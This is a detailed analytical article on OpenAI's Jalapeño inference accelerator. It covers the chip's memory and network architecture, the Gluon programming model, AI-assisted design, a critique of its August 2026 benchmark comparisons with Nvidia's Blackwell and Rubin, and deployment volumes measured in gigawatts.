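Before serving starts, the software cuts a layer's weight matrix into 64 pieces and stores each piece in the memory slice of the core that will use it. When a token arrives, all 64 cores read their pieces at the same time and multiply them by the layer's input. If the cut divides the terms of each sum among the cores, each core holds only a partial result. The cores must then add up the 64 partial results and share the total before the next layer can begin.

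Adding up and sharing is a collective operation, meaning that all the cores take part. Jalapeño has a separate on-chip network for the common collective operations. They recur in every layer and have a known pattern, so a network that carries nothing else can complete them with little delay, and some of the communication can overlap with arithmetic. A general network carries all other traffic and also leads off the chip. Shan and colleagues say the simpler networks and memory system save a huge amount of power compared with Nvidia's and Google's designs, but they give no figure.

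The main drawback of the slices is that the software has to place weights and KV cache well, because all 64 cores wait for the slowest one. If one core's piece takes 20% longer than the others, the whole step takes 20% longer. Placement is easiest for models that do the same work for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the text, so some imbalance is hard to avoid. The collective network has drawbacks too, since it takes up silicon and helps only with the patterns its designers foresaw.

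The repetition also lets OpenAI switch off a faulty core or memory channel and still use the die, according to Shan and colleagues. This is valuable because the die is nearly the maximum size, and large dies are more likely than small ones to contain a defect.

### Caches in place of managed memory

Jalapeño's cores also differ from the usual design. Other AI accelerators generally give each core a scratchpad, a small fast memory that the program manages. The program starts copying a block of data from HBM into the scratchpad, does other work in the meantime, waits at a barrier until the copy is complete, and then computes. The timing is easy to predict, but every copy and barrier adds a fixed delay. This delay hardly matters when there is a lot of work per block, but it can take up much of the total time when the batch is small.

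Jalapeño's cores have a conventional cache instead. The program reads an address, and the hardware fetches the data if the cache doesn't already hold it. Prefetching and out-of-order execution keep the core from stalling. Prefetching requests data before the program needs it, and out-of-order execution lets the core carry on with later instructions while an earlier one waits for its data. Ordinary computer processors have worked this way for decades, but Shan and colleagues describe it as a large break from other AI chips.

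Performance then depends on good prefetching. If a read takes half a microsecond, a core needs about 120 kilobytes of reads in progress at all times to use its full 240 GB/s. The core sits idle if requests go out too late, and requests sent too early can push useful data out of the cache. TechInsights also says that software-managed copying is more deterministic. The extra control logic takes some chip area and power as well.

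Data placement and communication between cores are explicit and predictable, but the exact timing inside a core is not, so OpenAI's description of the chip as a "clear, predictable programming target" is only partly true. To handle this, OpenAI has AI search for the prefetch pattern that suits each matrix shape. The design would be much less attractive if engineers had to do all that tuning by hand.

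### The rack and the network

Large models need many chips, so the basic unit of the design is the rack. Each rack holds 16 trays, called Vindaloo, with eight Jalapeño chips per tray, for a total of 128 chips. A second rack beside it holds 16 host trays, called Katsu, each with two AMD server processors. Each host tray connects to its own Vindaloo tray through eight cables and does the ordinary computing that the accelerators can't do by themselves.

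The published totals agree with the figures for a single chip:

| | One chip | Rack of 128 | System of 2,048 | Published system total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, MXFP4 | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 1.7 EFLOP/s | 27.4 EFLOP/s | 27 EFLOP/s |
| Memory | 216 GiB | 27 TiB | 432 TiB | 432 TiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 1.97 PB/s | 31.5 PB/s | 32 PB/s |
| Chip power rating | 700 W | 90 kW | 1.4 MW | none given |

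The rack figures also show how much power goes to things other than the chips. Shan and colleagues give roughly 160 kilowatts for the accelerator and host racks together, or about 1,250 watts for each of the 128 chips, which are rated at 700 watts. The accelerator rack accounts for 130 kilowatts, of which the chips use 90 at their full rating. The host rack needs 31 kilowatts in production, although OpenAI sets aside 50 for it. Counting the full 50 would bring the total to 180.

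Each chip has two sets of network connections. The first runs at 600 GB/s and links the chip to the other 127 in its rack through copper cables and six Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switches. The second runs at 200 GB/s and links up to 2,048 chips across 16 racks, using copper inside the rack and optical fiber between racks. The first set is faster because tensor parallelism, which splits the work of a single matrix across several chips, requires them to exchange results in every layer, and all other work has to wait for the exchange. OpenAI judged that expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips, needs less bandwidth.

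Jalapeño has 32 network lanes, 24 for the rack and 8 for the wider system, each running at 200 gigabits per second. OpenAI confirmed that speed in the question session at Hot Chips, Tom's Hardware reports. Shan and colleagues describe the connections as "32 lanes of 800G", but at 800 gigabits per second the 24 rack lanes would carry 2,400 GB/s, four times the 600 GB/s they give in the same passage. Their 600 GB/s figure works out to 200 gigabits per second per lane, and the other 8 lanes come out the same. That rate also fits the switches, since 128 chips at 4.8 terabits per second need 614.4 terabits per second in total, exactly what six switches of 102.4 terabits per second provide. The "800" may be a confusion with the chip's total network bandwidth, which is 800 GB/s.

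It isn't obvious that OpenAI needs 2,048 connected chips. Shan and colleagues defend the network, at about 10% of the system's cost, as cheap insurance for future models with 10 to 20 trillion weights or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. But 20 trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 10 terabytes, and a single rack holds almost 30. Long contexts are a better reason for the network. If such a model stored as much cache per token as the 70-billion-weight Llama does, one request of 4 million tokens would need 1.3 terabytes, and a rack holding the weights would have room for about 15 such requests. Spreading the experts over more racks can also reduce the number of weights each chip has to read.

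### One kind of chip for the whole request

OpenAI's speakers divided a request into three stages: prefill, decode and drafting, which is part of speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. In OpenAI's example, seven runs of the draft model and one of the large model produce up to eight tokens. Checking the guesses, like ordinary decode, mainly needs memory bandwidth. Drafting mainly needs low latency, because the draft model is small and produces its guesses one after another. OpenAI ran Jalapeño's published tests without speculative decoding.

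Many operators run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines, a practice called disaggregation. OpenAI runs all three stages on the same Jalapeño chips. A single long request shows the difference most clearly. Suppose someone sends the 70-billion-weight Llama model a 128,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

With separate pools, the request first waits for a free machine in the prefill pool, which reads the prompt and builds a 42.9-gigabyte KV cache. The system sends this cache across the network to the decode pool. Over a 400-gigabit connection the transfer takes about 0.9 seconds, although a well-designed system sends the first layers while prefill is still working on the later ones. The request then waits for a place in the decode pool, which writes the answer. If the draft model runs in a third pool, it and the main model must exchange messages for every group of guesses.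 At eight tokens per group, a 1,000-token answer takes at least 125 groups and 250 trips across the network.

With a single pool, the same group of Jalapeño chips handles a request from start to finish. During prefill, the matrix engines do most of the computation, and the cores store the KV cache in their own memory slices. For drafting and checking, the chips switch off the circuits they don't need and read the cache from those slices, so it never crosses the network between stages. Some of the silicon is always idle, but according to ServeTheHome, OpenAI argues that this is less wasteful than adding a second type of accelerator, which would draw power for its own memory, network and package even when idle.

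OpenAI also argues that the mix of work keeps changing. For example, 100 chips might be split into a prefill pool of 40 and a decode pool of 60 to match current traffic. If users then send longer prompts and get shorter answers, the same number of requests might need 60 chips for prefill and 40 for decode. The prefill pool could then handle only two thirds of the requests, which would keep about 27 of the decode chips busy and leave the other 33 idle. A single pool of 100 general chips could still handle all the requests. Specialized chips would have to be 50% more efficient than general ones to make up for the loss.

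Shan and colleagues point out that the ratio of input to output has shifted considerably as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then to agents, which reread long histories many times. A company that fixes the proportions of two kinds of chip has to guess this ratio years ahead.

Separate pools still have advantages. OpenAI's choice surprised Shan and colleagues because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot from disaggregation, even when both pools use the same GPU. They think disaggregation can be the better choice where demand is large, stable and predictable. Separate pools also keep one user's long prompt from interrupting other users' answers. In a shared pool, the 128,000-token prompt would occupy eight Jalapeño chips for at least 0.17 seconds at their peak rate, pausing any answers already in progress on those chips. Operators can cut the prompt into chunks and process other users'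 tokens in between, but then the long prompt takes longer.

The cache transfer is also less of an obstacle on a good network, which OpenAI has. zartbot reports that in one commercial service with separate pools, a better transfer protocol cut the wait for the first token by 40%. A slow transfer can therefore add a substantial delay, but a good network can remove much of it. If eight of OpenAI's chips sent the 42.9-gigabyte cache over their slower, 200 GB/s connections, the transfer would take less than 0.03 seconds.

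So the argument about delay is fairly weak for Jalapeño, at least between prefill and decode. The argument about idle chips is stronger, but mainly as a case against building two kinds of chip, because an operator with identical chips can reassign them between pools in software when demand shifts. OpenAI could still split its Jalapeño chips into prefill and decode pools if that turned out to be faster, whereas a company with specialized chips could not easily undo the split. Because the workload is still changing so quickly, one general inference chip looks like the safer choice for a first design, even if it gives up some efficiency.

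### The Gluon programming model

Engineers program Jalapeño in Gluon, a language that OpenAI built on top of Triton, its older language for GPU kernels. In both, the programmer writes one program, and many copies of it run at once on different parts of the data. Gluon gives the programmer more control over the hardware than Triton does. OpenAI also uses Gluon on Nvidia's GPUs.

On Jalapeño, each copy of the program stays on one physical core and works through its share of the matrix piece by piece. The programmer decides which core gets which pieces, whereas on a GPU a hardware scheduler usually decides. Control over placement is essential when each core has its own memory, because work placed on the wrong core is far from its data.

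Gluon's most distinctive feature is the layout, a precise rule for which piece of hardware holds which number. A layout might assign the number in row 6, column 7 of a matrix to a particular register of a particular core. OpenAI developed a form of algebra for these rules, called Linear Layouts, that lets software convert one layout into another and prove that every number ends up in the right place.

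OpenAI also tries to keep the host processors from slowing inference. Normally, a host starts a new kernel for each operation, and each start takes time. OpenAI's "gigakernel" is one very large program that contains the whole inference process and loops on the chip.

All this makes programming laborious. Shan and colleagues compare OpenAI's kernels to assembly code, the lowest level at which people normally write programs, and say that some run to about 3,000 lines. A chip seller could hardly expect thousands of customers to write code this way, but OpenAI only has to satisfy its own engineers, who can have AI write much of it.

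### What AI contributed

In June OpenAI had said only that its models sped up "parts of" the design and optimization work. The Hot Chips talk gave some measurements. According to Shan and colleagues, AI made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller, and the new circuits also had better timing and power than the first versions. ServeTheHome reports a 56% gain over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but doesn't specify whether the gain is in area, power or speed.

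These gains are useful, but they save a smaller share of the whole chip. If the matrix engines took up 30% of the die, making them 10% smaller would free 3% of it. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes OpenAI's president describing "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimized, but "massive" is too strong for the two large blocks with published figures. The quality of the human baseline is also hard to judge. A team in a hurry may have planned to polish its circuits later, and Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not make clear the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind its comparison.

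AI's effect on the schedule may have mattered more. Brockman said the models found optimizations that would have taken human designers weeks. OpenAI wrote the design in XLS, a more abstract hardware language than the usual ones, and zartbot considers the switch a precondition for using AI. The team could make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL, though changes that late are normally risky. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026), published in November, describes how OpenAI has since done similar work on an AMD product and on processor cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set.

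AI's other contribution was to speed up the chip's kernels. Engineers first made sure that a kernel gave correct results, and an internal AI system then searched for faster versions. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI says these figures apply only to the selected blocks, not to the full model. For example, if such blocks took 60% of the running time and became 1.8 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.4 times as fast.

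The software work also went quickly. OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 uses until it prepared to test that model. Codex then wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Within eight days, the team went from splitting a model over 8 chips (one tray) to splitting it over 32. At some settings, the chip's output more than doubled in under two weeks. Gains that fast also mean the earlier kernels were far from the hardware's limits.

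Outside analysts disagree about how mature the software is. Shan and colleagues call it "already proven", while TechInsights lists its maturity as a weak point. TechInsights's view fits OpenAI's account better, because in late August OpenAI still listed maturing the software among the tasks left before deployment.

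## What the benchmark tests of Jalapeño show

Jalapeño's architects put much of their effort into cutting the small delays that slow decode. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI published the first measurements of how well this worked. The tests used three open-weight models and compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, both from the Blackwell generation. At peak throughput Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia hardware, and its end-to-end latency was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower. Nearly every public performance figure for the chip comes from this one round of tests, so those figures depend heavily on how OpenAI set it up.

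### How the tests worked

OpenAI used InferenceX, an open-source benchmark from SemiAnalysis, to test Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis introduced the benchmark in October 2025 as InferenceMAX (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025). It measures a whole serving system, including the software, and SemiAnalysis keeps updating the results because the software keeps improving.

In the version OpenAI ran, each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of about 1,000, with no follow-up. The tester chooses how many requests the system handles at once and how to split the model over the chips. The test records total tokens per second and the speed each user sees, and repeating it at many settings gives a curve relating the two. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes one GPU configuration in which raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput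 from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The best settings form the Pareto frontier, the set of points where a system can't improve one measure without giving up some of the other.

InferenceX normally reports throughput per GPU, but OpenAI divided throughput by the power rating of each chip package. The ratings are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI compared its runs with the best results for other accelerators as of July 2026.

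OpenAI's engineers ran the tests in their own lab, and SemiAnalysis staff watched some of the runs. The staff also confirmed that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This accuracy check matters because a system can gain speed by rounding its numbers so coarsely that its answers get worse. Shan and colleagues caution that OpenAI supplied all the performance figures and that they did not run the full set of InferenceX tests themselves.

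That makes the evidence stronger than a company's slide but weaker than a test by someone with unsupervised access to the chip. OpenAI chose the models, the request size, the rival chips and the unit of measurement, so selection is a larger risk than faked runs, which are unlikely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, noted on the day of publication that OpenAI had conducted the tests and that the Nvidia chip had already been superseded.

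### The results for the three models

In each pair of numbers below, Jalapeño's comes first.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 120 billion | 670 billion | 1 trillion |
| Comparison system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak throughput, tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5×) |
| End-to-end latency, seconds | 1.03 / 1.80 (1.7×) | 1.65 / 5.99 (3.6×) | 1.56 / 5.31 (3.4×) |
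| Shortest time between tokens, milliseconds | 0.69 / 1.87 (2.7×) | 1.43 / 5.90 (4.1×) | 1.44 / 5.48 (3.8×) |
| The same, as tokens per second per user | 1,459 / 535 | 700 / 169 | 694 / 182 |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the rival's fastest speed | 22,935 / 427 (54×) | 12,258 / 118 (104×) | 6,744 / 120 (56×) |

The first ratio for GPT-OSS is 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt divided by 44,960, or 1.9. A Jalapeño chip is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so each one processed about 59,800 tokens per second. Each GB200, rated at 1.2 kilowatts, processed about 54,000. A Jalapeño chip was therefore only 11% faster than a GB200, and most of its lead per kilowatt comes from its lower power rating.

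On the two larger models, the GB300 had higher throughput per chip than Jalapeño. It processed about 16,500 DeepSeek tokens per second against Jalapeño's 13,700, and its lead on Kimi was about 30%. A GB300 package holds two compute dies and Jalapeño's holds one, so comparing them per chip isn't very fair. Throughput per watt is the more useful measure for OpenAI if power is what limits its data centers. An operator with plenty of power and little floor space would care more about throughput per chip.

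OpenAI calls the tokens in these throughput figures "mixed". The figures are consistent with counting prompt and answer tokens together, in which case about eight of every nine are prompt tokens. The peak figures therefore depend heavily on prefill, while the time between tokens measures only decode.

The latency and peak throughput figures also come from different settings. On DeepSeek R1, generating 1,000 tokens at 1.43 milliseconds each takes 1.43 of the 1.65 seconds, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for processing the prompt and any waiting. The chip can respond this fast only when it has very few requests, whereas it reaches peak throughput with large batches.

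### Where the 54-fold and 104-fold figures come from

The last row of the table has the most dramatic numbers. OpenAI got them by finding the highest speed per user that the Nvidia system could reach and comparing the two systems' throughput at that speed.

For the GB300 on DeepSeek R1, the limit was 169 tokens per second. It got there by serving a single user with a whole group of GPUs, as the arithmetic confirms. A request of 9,000 tokens that finishes in 5.99 seconds comes to about 1,500 tokens per second. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, that takes 12.7 kilowatts of rated power, or about nine GPUs. (The real group was probably eight, since 8,000 and 1,000 are only nominal lengths.)

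At 169 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño can still serve a large batch, and it keeps 62% of its peak throughput (12,258 of 19,641). The GB300's throughput falls 99% from its peak, from 11,781 to 118. Jalapeño's throughput at this setting is about 104 times the GB300's.

Jalapeño's throughput must also fall sharply, but at a much higher speed. At its limit of 700 tokens per second, it finishes one request in 1.65 seconds, a throughput of about 5,500 tokens per second. If eight chips handled the request, that is about 970 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 5% of the chip's peak. With 32 chips, it would be under 250. OpenAI could not have given a ratio between Jalapeño's throughput and the GB300's at that speed, because the GB300 did not reach it.

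Nvidia's marketing benefits from the same effect. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that Rubin's largest lead over the GB300, 5.4-fold, appears at the highest speed the GB300 can reach. The ratio rises sharply there because the GB300 is failing, not because Rubin is performing better.

At less extreme speeds, the ratio is smaller but can still be large. On Kimi K2.5, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño at more than nine times the next best chip when each user gets 100 tokens per second. That is between the ratio of 1.5 at peak throughput and the ratio of 56 at the GB300's limit. The relevant ratio is close to 1.5 for cheap bulk work but could easily be 10 or more for a premium fast mode.

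Better software can also make Nvidia's GPUs faster for a single user. TileRT, an open-source engine, keeps one program running on the GPU throughout decode, much as OpenAI's gigakernel does. On GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, SemiAnalysis measured 340 tokens per second per user with TileRT on eight B200 GPUs. The previous best was 181, on a GB300 system. But TileRT served only one request at a time, and each GPU processed just 160 tokens per second in total, so it narrows the gap with Jalapeño much more in speed than in efficiency.

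### Rated power, measured power and the rest of the rack

Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but never sustained more than 550 in these tests. Dividing its throughput by 550 watts instead of 700 would raise its throughput per kilowatt by 27%. That comparison would be fair only if it also used the GPUs' measured power, which OpenAI did not publish. GPUs often run below their ratings too. If the GB300 also drew 79% of its rating, or about 1,100 watts, the ratios would not change. If it drew its full 1,400 watts, OpenAI's method understated Jalapeño's lead by about a fifth.

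The ratings also exclude the power used by the rest of the rack, which probably favors Jalapeño. The Jalapeño racks need about 1,250 watts per chip, or 1.8 times the chip's rating. A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs would have to draw 180 kilowatts to have the same overhead. If it drew 140 kilowatts, or 1.4 times the GPUs' combined rating, Jalapeño's lead in running DeepSeek would shrink from 1.7 times to 1.3 times.

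Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell at peak throughput is likely to be smaller than OpenAI's ratios suggest. But Jalapeño still beats Blackwell in almost every scenario Shan and colleagues looked at in their main chart, which counts all the power a data center must supply.

### Single-token and multi-token prediction

Jalapeño ran without multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, and the GPUs almost certainly did too. OpenAI's charts label all the runs in the table as single-token, although ServeTheHome's live notes describe the Nvidia baselines as using multi-token prediction. The labels are more credible because the GB300 stops at 169 tokens per second in OpenAI's DeepSeek test, while Ibarra and colleagues show it reaching 300 on the same model with requests of the same size.

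The table compares the hardware like for like, but it makes Jalapeño look better against the GB300 than it would in an operator's service, because multi-token prediction was already available for the GB300 and anyone selling a fast service would turn it on.

OpenAI also compared Jalapeño with a GB300 using multi-token prediction, but only on DeepSeek R1. Jalapeño, generating one token at a time, had about 1.5 times the peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower latency. Its advantages had been 1.7 and 3.6 times when the GB300 also generated one token at a time. Multi-token prediction therefore raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about 10% but cut its latency from 6 seconds to about 3.6. The difference makes sense because a chip serving one user has idle arithmetic units that can check the drafted tokens in almost no extra time. At peak throughput those units are busy, and every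 incorrect token wastes some of their work.

This is the most useful comparison OpenAI published, because it measures what Jalapeño could do in August against what a GB300 owner could do. It also makes the 104-fold figure much less significant, because with multi-token prediction the GB300 can exceed 169 tokens per second, so the GPUs can serve more than one user at that speed.

It may also explain why OpenAI's summary gives Jalapeño "2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance" on highly interactive work when the single-token ratios start at 2.7. A ratio of 2.1 would fit a GB300 running at about 330 tokens per second, which it can reach only with multi-token prediction.

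OpenAI expects the technique to make Jalapeño three to five times faster at the same efficiency, and Shan and colleagues expect it to cut the cost per token by a similar factor. Neither has shown measurements of these gains on the chip. In OpenAI's test, the technique improved the GB300 by much less, at least at the two ends of the curve. If Jalapeño gained only as much as the GB300 did, its lead over the GB300 would return to about 1.7 times in throughput and 3.6 times in latency.

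### Short requests and older models

Coding agents send their whole history back to the model at every step, so prompts get very long and most of each prompt repeats the last one. A single 8,000-token question is therefore no longer a typical request. SemiAnalysis built a second benchmark, AgentX, from recorded coding-agent sessions. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request in AgentX's first dataset has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. This is about 320 input tokens for each output token, compared with 8 in OpenAI's test.

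According to SemiAnalysis, a system can in theory reuse a median of 99.2% of that input if it has kept the KV cache from earlier steps and can find it again. AgentX therefore tests the software that routes requests, stores caches and moves them to cheaper memory. The 8,000-token test barely uses that software, and Shan and colleagues say the shorter test is much easier to tune for. They had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño.

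*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced the benchmark only one day before OpenAI published, so its absence was not suspicious in August. It is hard to say which side the omission favors. Jalapeño has a lot of memory for its power, with 216 GiB at 700 watts against Rubin's 288 GB at 1,800 watts or more, and long contexts need both capacity and bandwidth. But its serving software had run on real chips for only a few months, while thousands of engineers have worked on Nvidia's.

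The models were also old by 2026 standards. Ibarra and colleagues say DeepSeek R1 is no longer widely used, and Nvidia and AMD had already published results for newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Old models favor Nvidia in one respect, because it has had much longer to improve its software for them than OpenAI's team, which had about two months. But OpenAI also avoided the harder task of getting newer, larger models running on a new chip.

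Memory capacity wouldn't have been the obstacle to running Kimi K3 on Jalapeño. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,490 GB in the 4-bit format Jalapeño uses, and one tray of eight chips holds about 1,860 GB, which leaves some room for caches.

OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage grew further on its own frontier models but gives no figures. Its published results show no clear trend like this. The peak throughput ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7 to 1.5 as the models get larger, although the change of comparison chip from GB200 to GB300 may account for part of the first drop. The latency ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.6 and then falls to 3.4. Shan and colleagues do report one demonstration with an internal model, 5.3 Codex Spark, which produced a token every 1.2 milliseconds, or about 830 per second. They give no throughput at that speed, so the demonstration is little help in estimating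 cost.

### What the B0 stepping may add

All the results come from A0 silicon. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to improve performance per watt by 25%, which would raise the peak ratios in the table from 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 to about 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9. The ratio against a GB300 with multi-token prediction would also rise from 1.5 to about 1.9.

The 25% gain is a forecast, and the measured gain could be smaller for two reasons. The planned clock speed is only 6% above the A0 chips', and a faster clock does little for decode when memory is the limit, so most of the gain would have to come from lower power use or circuit fixes. OpenAI's method also divides by the chip's rated power, so a B0 chip that did the same work on less power would score no higher unless OpenAI lowered the 700-watt rating.

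Jalapeño was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it was first silicon, while the Blackwell chips were mature products. Its software was also new and was still getting much faster during the tests.

### The comparison with Vera Rubin

The most serious objection to OpenAI's results is that they compare Jalapeño, which uses HBM4 memory, with Nvidia's GB300, which uses the older HBM3E. Shan and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because by late August Nvidia was starting to ship Vera Rubin, which also uses HBM4. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300. For each watt of rated power, Jalapeño has about four times the GB300's memory bandwidth but only about twice Rubin's.

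Shan and colleagues therefore made their own comparison with Rubin, on DeepSeek R1. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per second per megawatt, even though Rubin was using multi-token prediction and Jalapeño was not. The two produced nearly the same number of output tokens per dollar.

These results imply that a megawatt of Jalapeño costs more to own and run than a megawatt of Rubin, because the chip produces more tokens per megawatt but the same number per dollar. Jalapeño could still be a good buy for a company short of power. The cost figures are less certain than the power figures because SemiAnalysis had to estimate the price of a chip that OpenAI had not yet put into production. It estimates that Rubin costs an owner-operator $3.57 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300.

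The Rubin data also have weaknesses. They come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that published them with Nvidia in July, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack that was not networked to other racks. Shan and colleagues still defend the comparison because they consider the two products to be at a similar stage. Rubin's design went to the factory in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's. They think OpenAI's software has progressed faster than Nvidia's.

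That is reasonable as a verdict on the two engineering teams, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to install in 2027, because Nvidia's software tends to improve a lot after launch. Rubin performed up to 10 times better per megawatt than the GB200 had in 2025, but at most 5.4 times better than Blackwell had in July 2026. The older systems' hardware was the same in both comparisons, and much of the difference came from a year of software improvements.

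Jalapeño's lead over Rubin is probably also uneven. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin delivered nearly twice Blackwell's throughput per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times at 200. Jalapeño led a GB300 with multi-token prediction by a factor of 1.5 at peak throughput. These ratios use different measures of power and different token counts, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. But they suggest that Rubin comes closest to Jalapeño, and may even beat it, when the chips serve large batches at modest speeds.

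The case for Jalapeño is stronger at high speeds. Ibarra and colleagues quote Rubin results only up to 350 tokens per second per user, with multi-token prediction, while Jalapeño reached 700 without it.

### Results published since August

Nvidia has released several stronger Rubin results since CoreWeave's. On 24 August, the day before OpenAI's announcement, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported Nvidia's own measurements on agentic coding sessions, in which Rubin achieved up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt. In October, Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, published an early result in which Rubin achieved 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on AgentX at the same speed per user (vLLM, 2026).

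The most detailed result came in November, from the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin delivered over 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second. Rubin processed 41,414 tokens per second on 100.9 kilowatts, or 410 per kilowatt. This is about 11 times the GB300's 37 per kilowatt, from 2,210 tokens per second on 60 kilowatts. The benchmark's organizers had verified the GB300's result, but Rubin's was still provisional.

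Part of this gap arises because the older system was near the end of its range, as it was for OpenAI's 104-fold figure. The GB300 system served 48 requests at once on 48 GPUs, while the Rubin system served 1,024 on 32. Even so, Rubin's lead over Blackwell is consistently larger on long agentic work than on short requests, where it was two- to fivefold. Jalapeño would need a similar jump to keep its advantage over Rubin on long agentic work, and nobody has published a test of whether it gets one.

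Other chip designers have moved toward AgentX, the harder test. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that many customers for Google's TPU were asking for AgentX results because spending on inference is shifting toward long agentic sessions. Amazon submitted its first AgentX results for its Trainium3 chip on 25 November. Faisal reports that Trainium3 achieved up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar, in a preview that did not include Rubin. As of early December, OpenAI appears not to have published any AgentX results for Jalapeño or any measurements from B0 silicon.

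## Production volumes and OpenAI's data-center plans

OpenAI ran its August benchmarks on engineering samples in a lab. It planned to put the first Jalapeño systems into service by the end of 2026. Broadcom forecast more than 6 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips, or roughly 5 million processors, by the end of 2028. Only 1.3 gigawatts of that was known to be under contract, and in October 2026 Broadcom was still in early talks about financing the chips.

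### From samples to volume

In his quarterly update to investors on 2 September, Hock Tan said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter that ended on 2 August and would keep shipping it in the next quarter, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* ("Broadcom Q3 2026 earnings call transcript"). He described shipments of Google's newest TPU and of an accelerator that Broadcom makes with Meta as production shipments, but didn't use that term for Jalapeño. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it was still qualifying the chip, so the units shipped by then were probably for testing.

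In late August, Shan and colleagues wrote that Jalapeño's "first production token" was coming soon, presumably meaning the first one it generates for a real user. OpenAI's next goal is to deploy 100 megawatts of the chips, but they give no date for it. OpenAI is also collecting reliability data with its data-center partners through January 2027, so the systems installed around the end of 2026 will be partly a trial. It is also trying to shorten the time between a rack's arrival at the loading dock and its entry into service.

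Bloomberg reported on 8 October that the first accelerators would go into use later in the year, with wider deployment in 2027, according to a summary by 龙玥 (2026) in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资* ("Broadcom plans to raise $30 billion in debt for OpenAI").

Tan told investors in September that Jalapeño was on track for the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027. He also had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. The 2028 figure is a forecast, whereas in June he called the 1.3 gigawatts a "contractual commitment", according to VectorShift's transcript. If both years go to plan, OpenAI will have at least 6.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and will need up to 3.7 more in 2029 to reach the 10 gigawatts announced in October 2025.

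The plan for 2027 looks tight. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually over the year, with most of the output at the end. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, and when an analyst added up the gigawatts in September, Tan replied that "we're talking about fiscal years". Chips that leave the factory in November or December 2027 would fall outside fiscal 2027, and they would still take time to reach a data center and start running. Much of the 1.3 gigawatts may not begin serving users until 2028.

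### Chips per gigawatt

OpenAI and Broadcom state volumes in gigawatts rather than numbers of chips. An accelerator rack and its host rack together draw 161 kilowatts for 128 Jalapeño chips, or 1.26 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips in some 620 pairs of racks. One gigawatt would power about 800,000 chips, and ten gigawatts about 8 million.

Reuters equated ten gigawatts with the electricity needs of more than 8 million American households. By that comparison, each Jalapeño chip, with its share of the rack, uses about as much electricity as one household.

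This arithmetic covers only the equipment in the two racks. The site also uses power for cooling and loses some when converting grid electricity for the racks. Operators also set aside more power than the equipment normally draws. OpenAI allows 50 kilowatts for the host rack, which normally draws 31. The table shows how much the count changes depending on what is included. The last row assumes 20% for overhead, which varies with a site's design and climate.

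| What the gigawatts cover | Power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Chips in 1 GW | Chips in 1.3 GW | Chips in 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ratings alone | 0.70 kW | 143,000 | 1.43 million | 1.86 million | 14.3 million |
| Both racks in use | 1.26 kW | 80,000 | 0.80 million | 1.03 million | 8.0 million |
| Both racks, with the full host allowance | 1.41 kW | 71,000 | 0.71 million | 0.92 million | 7.1 million |
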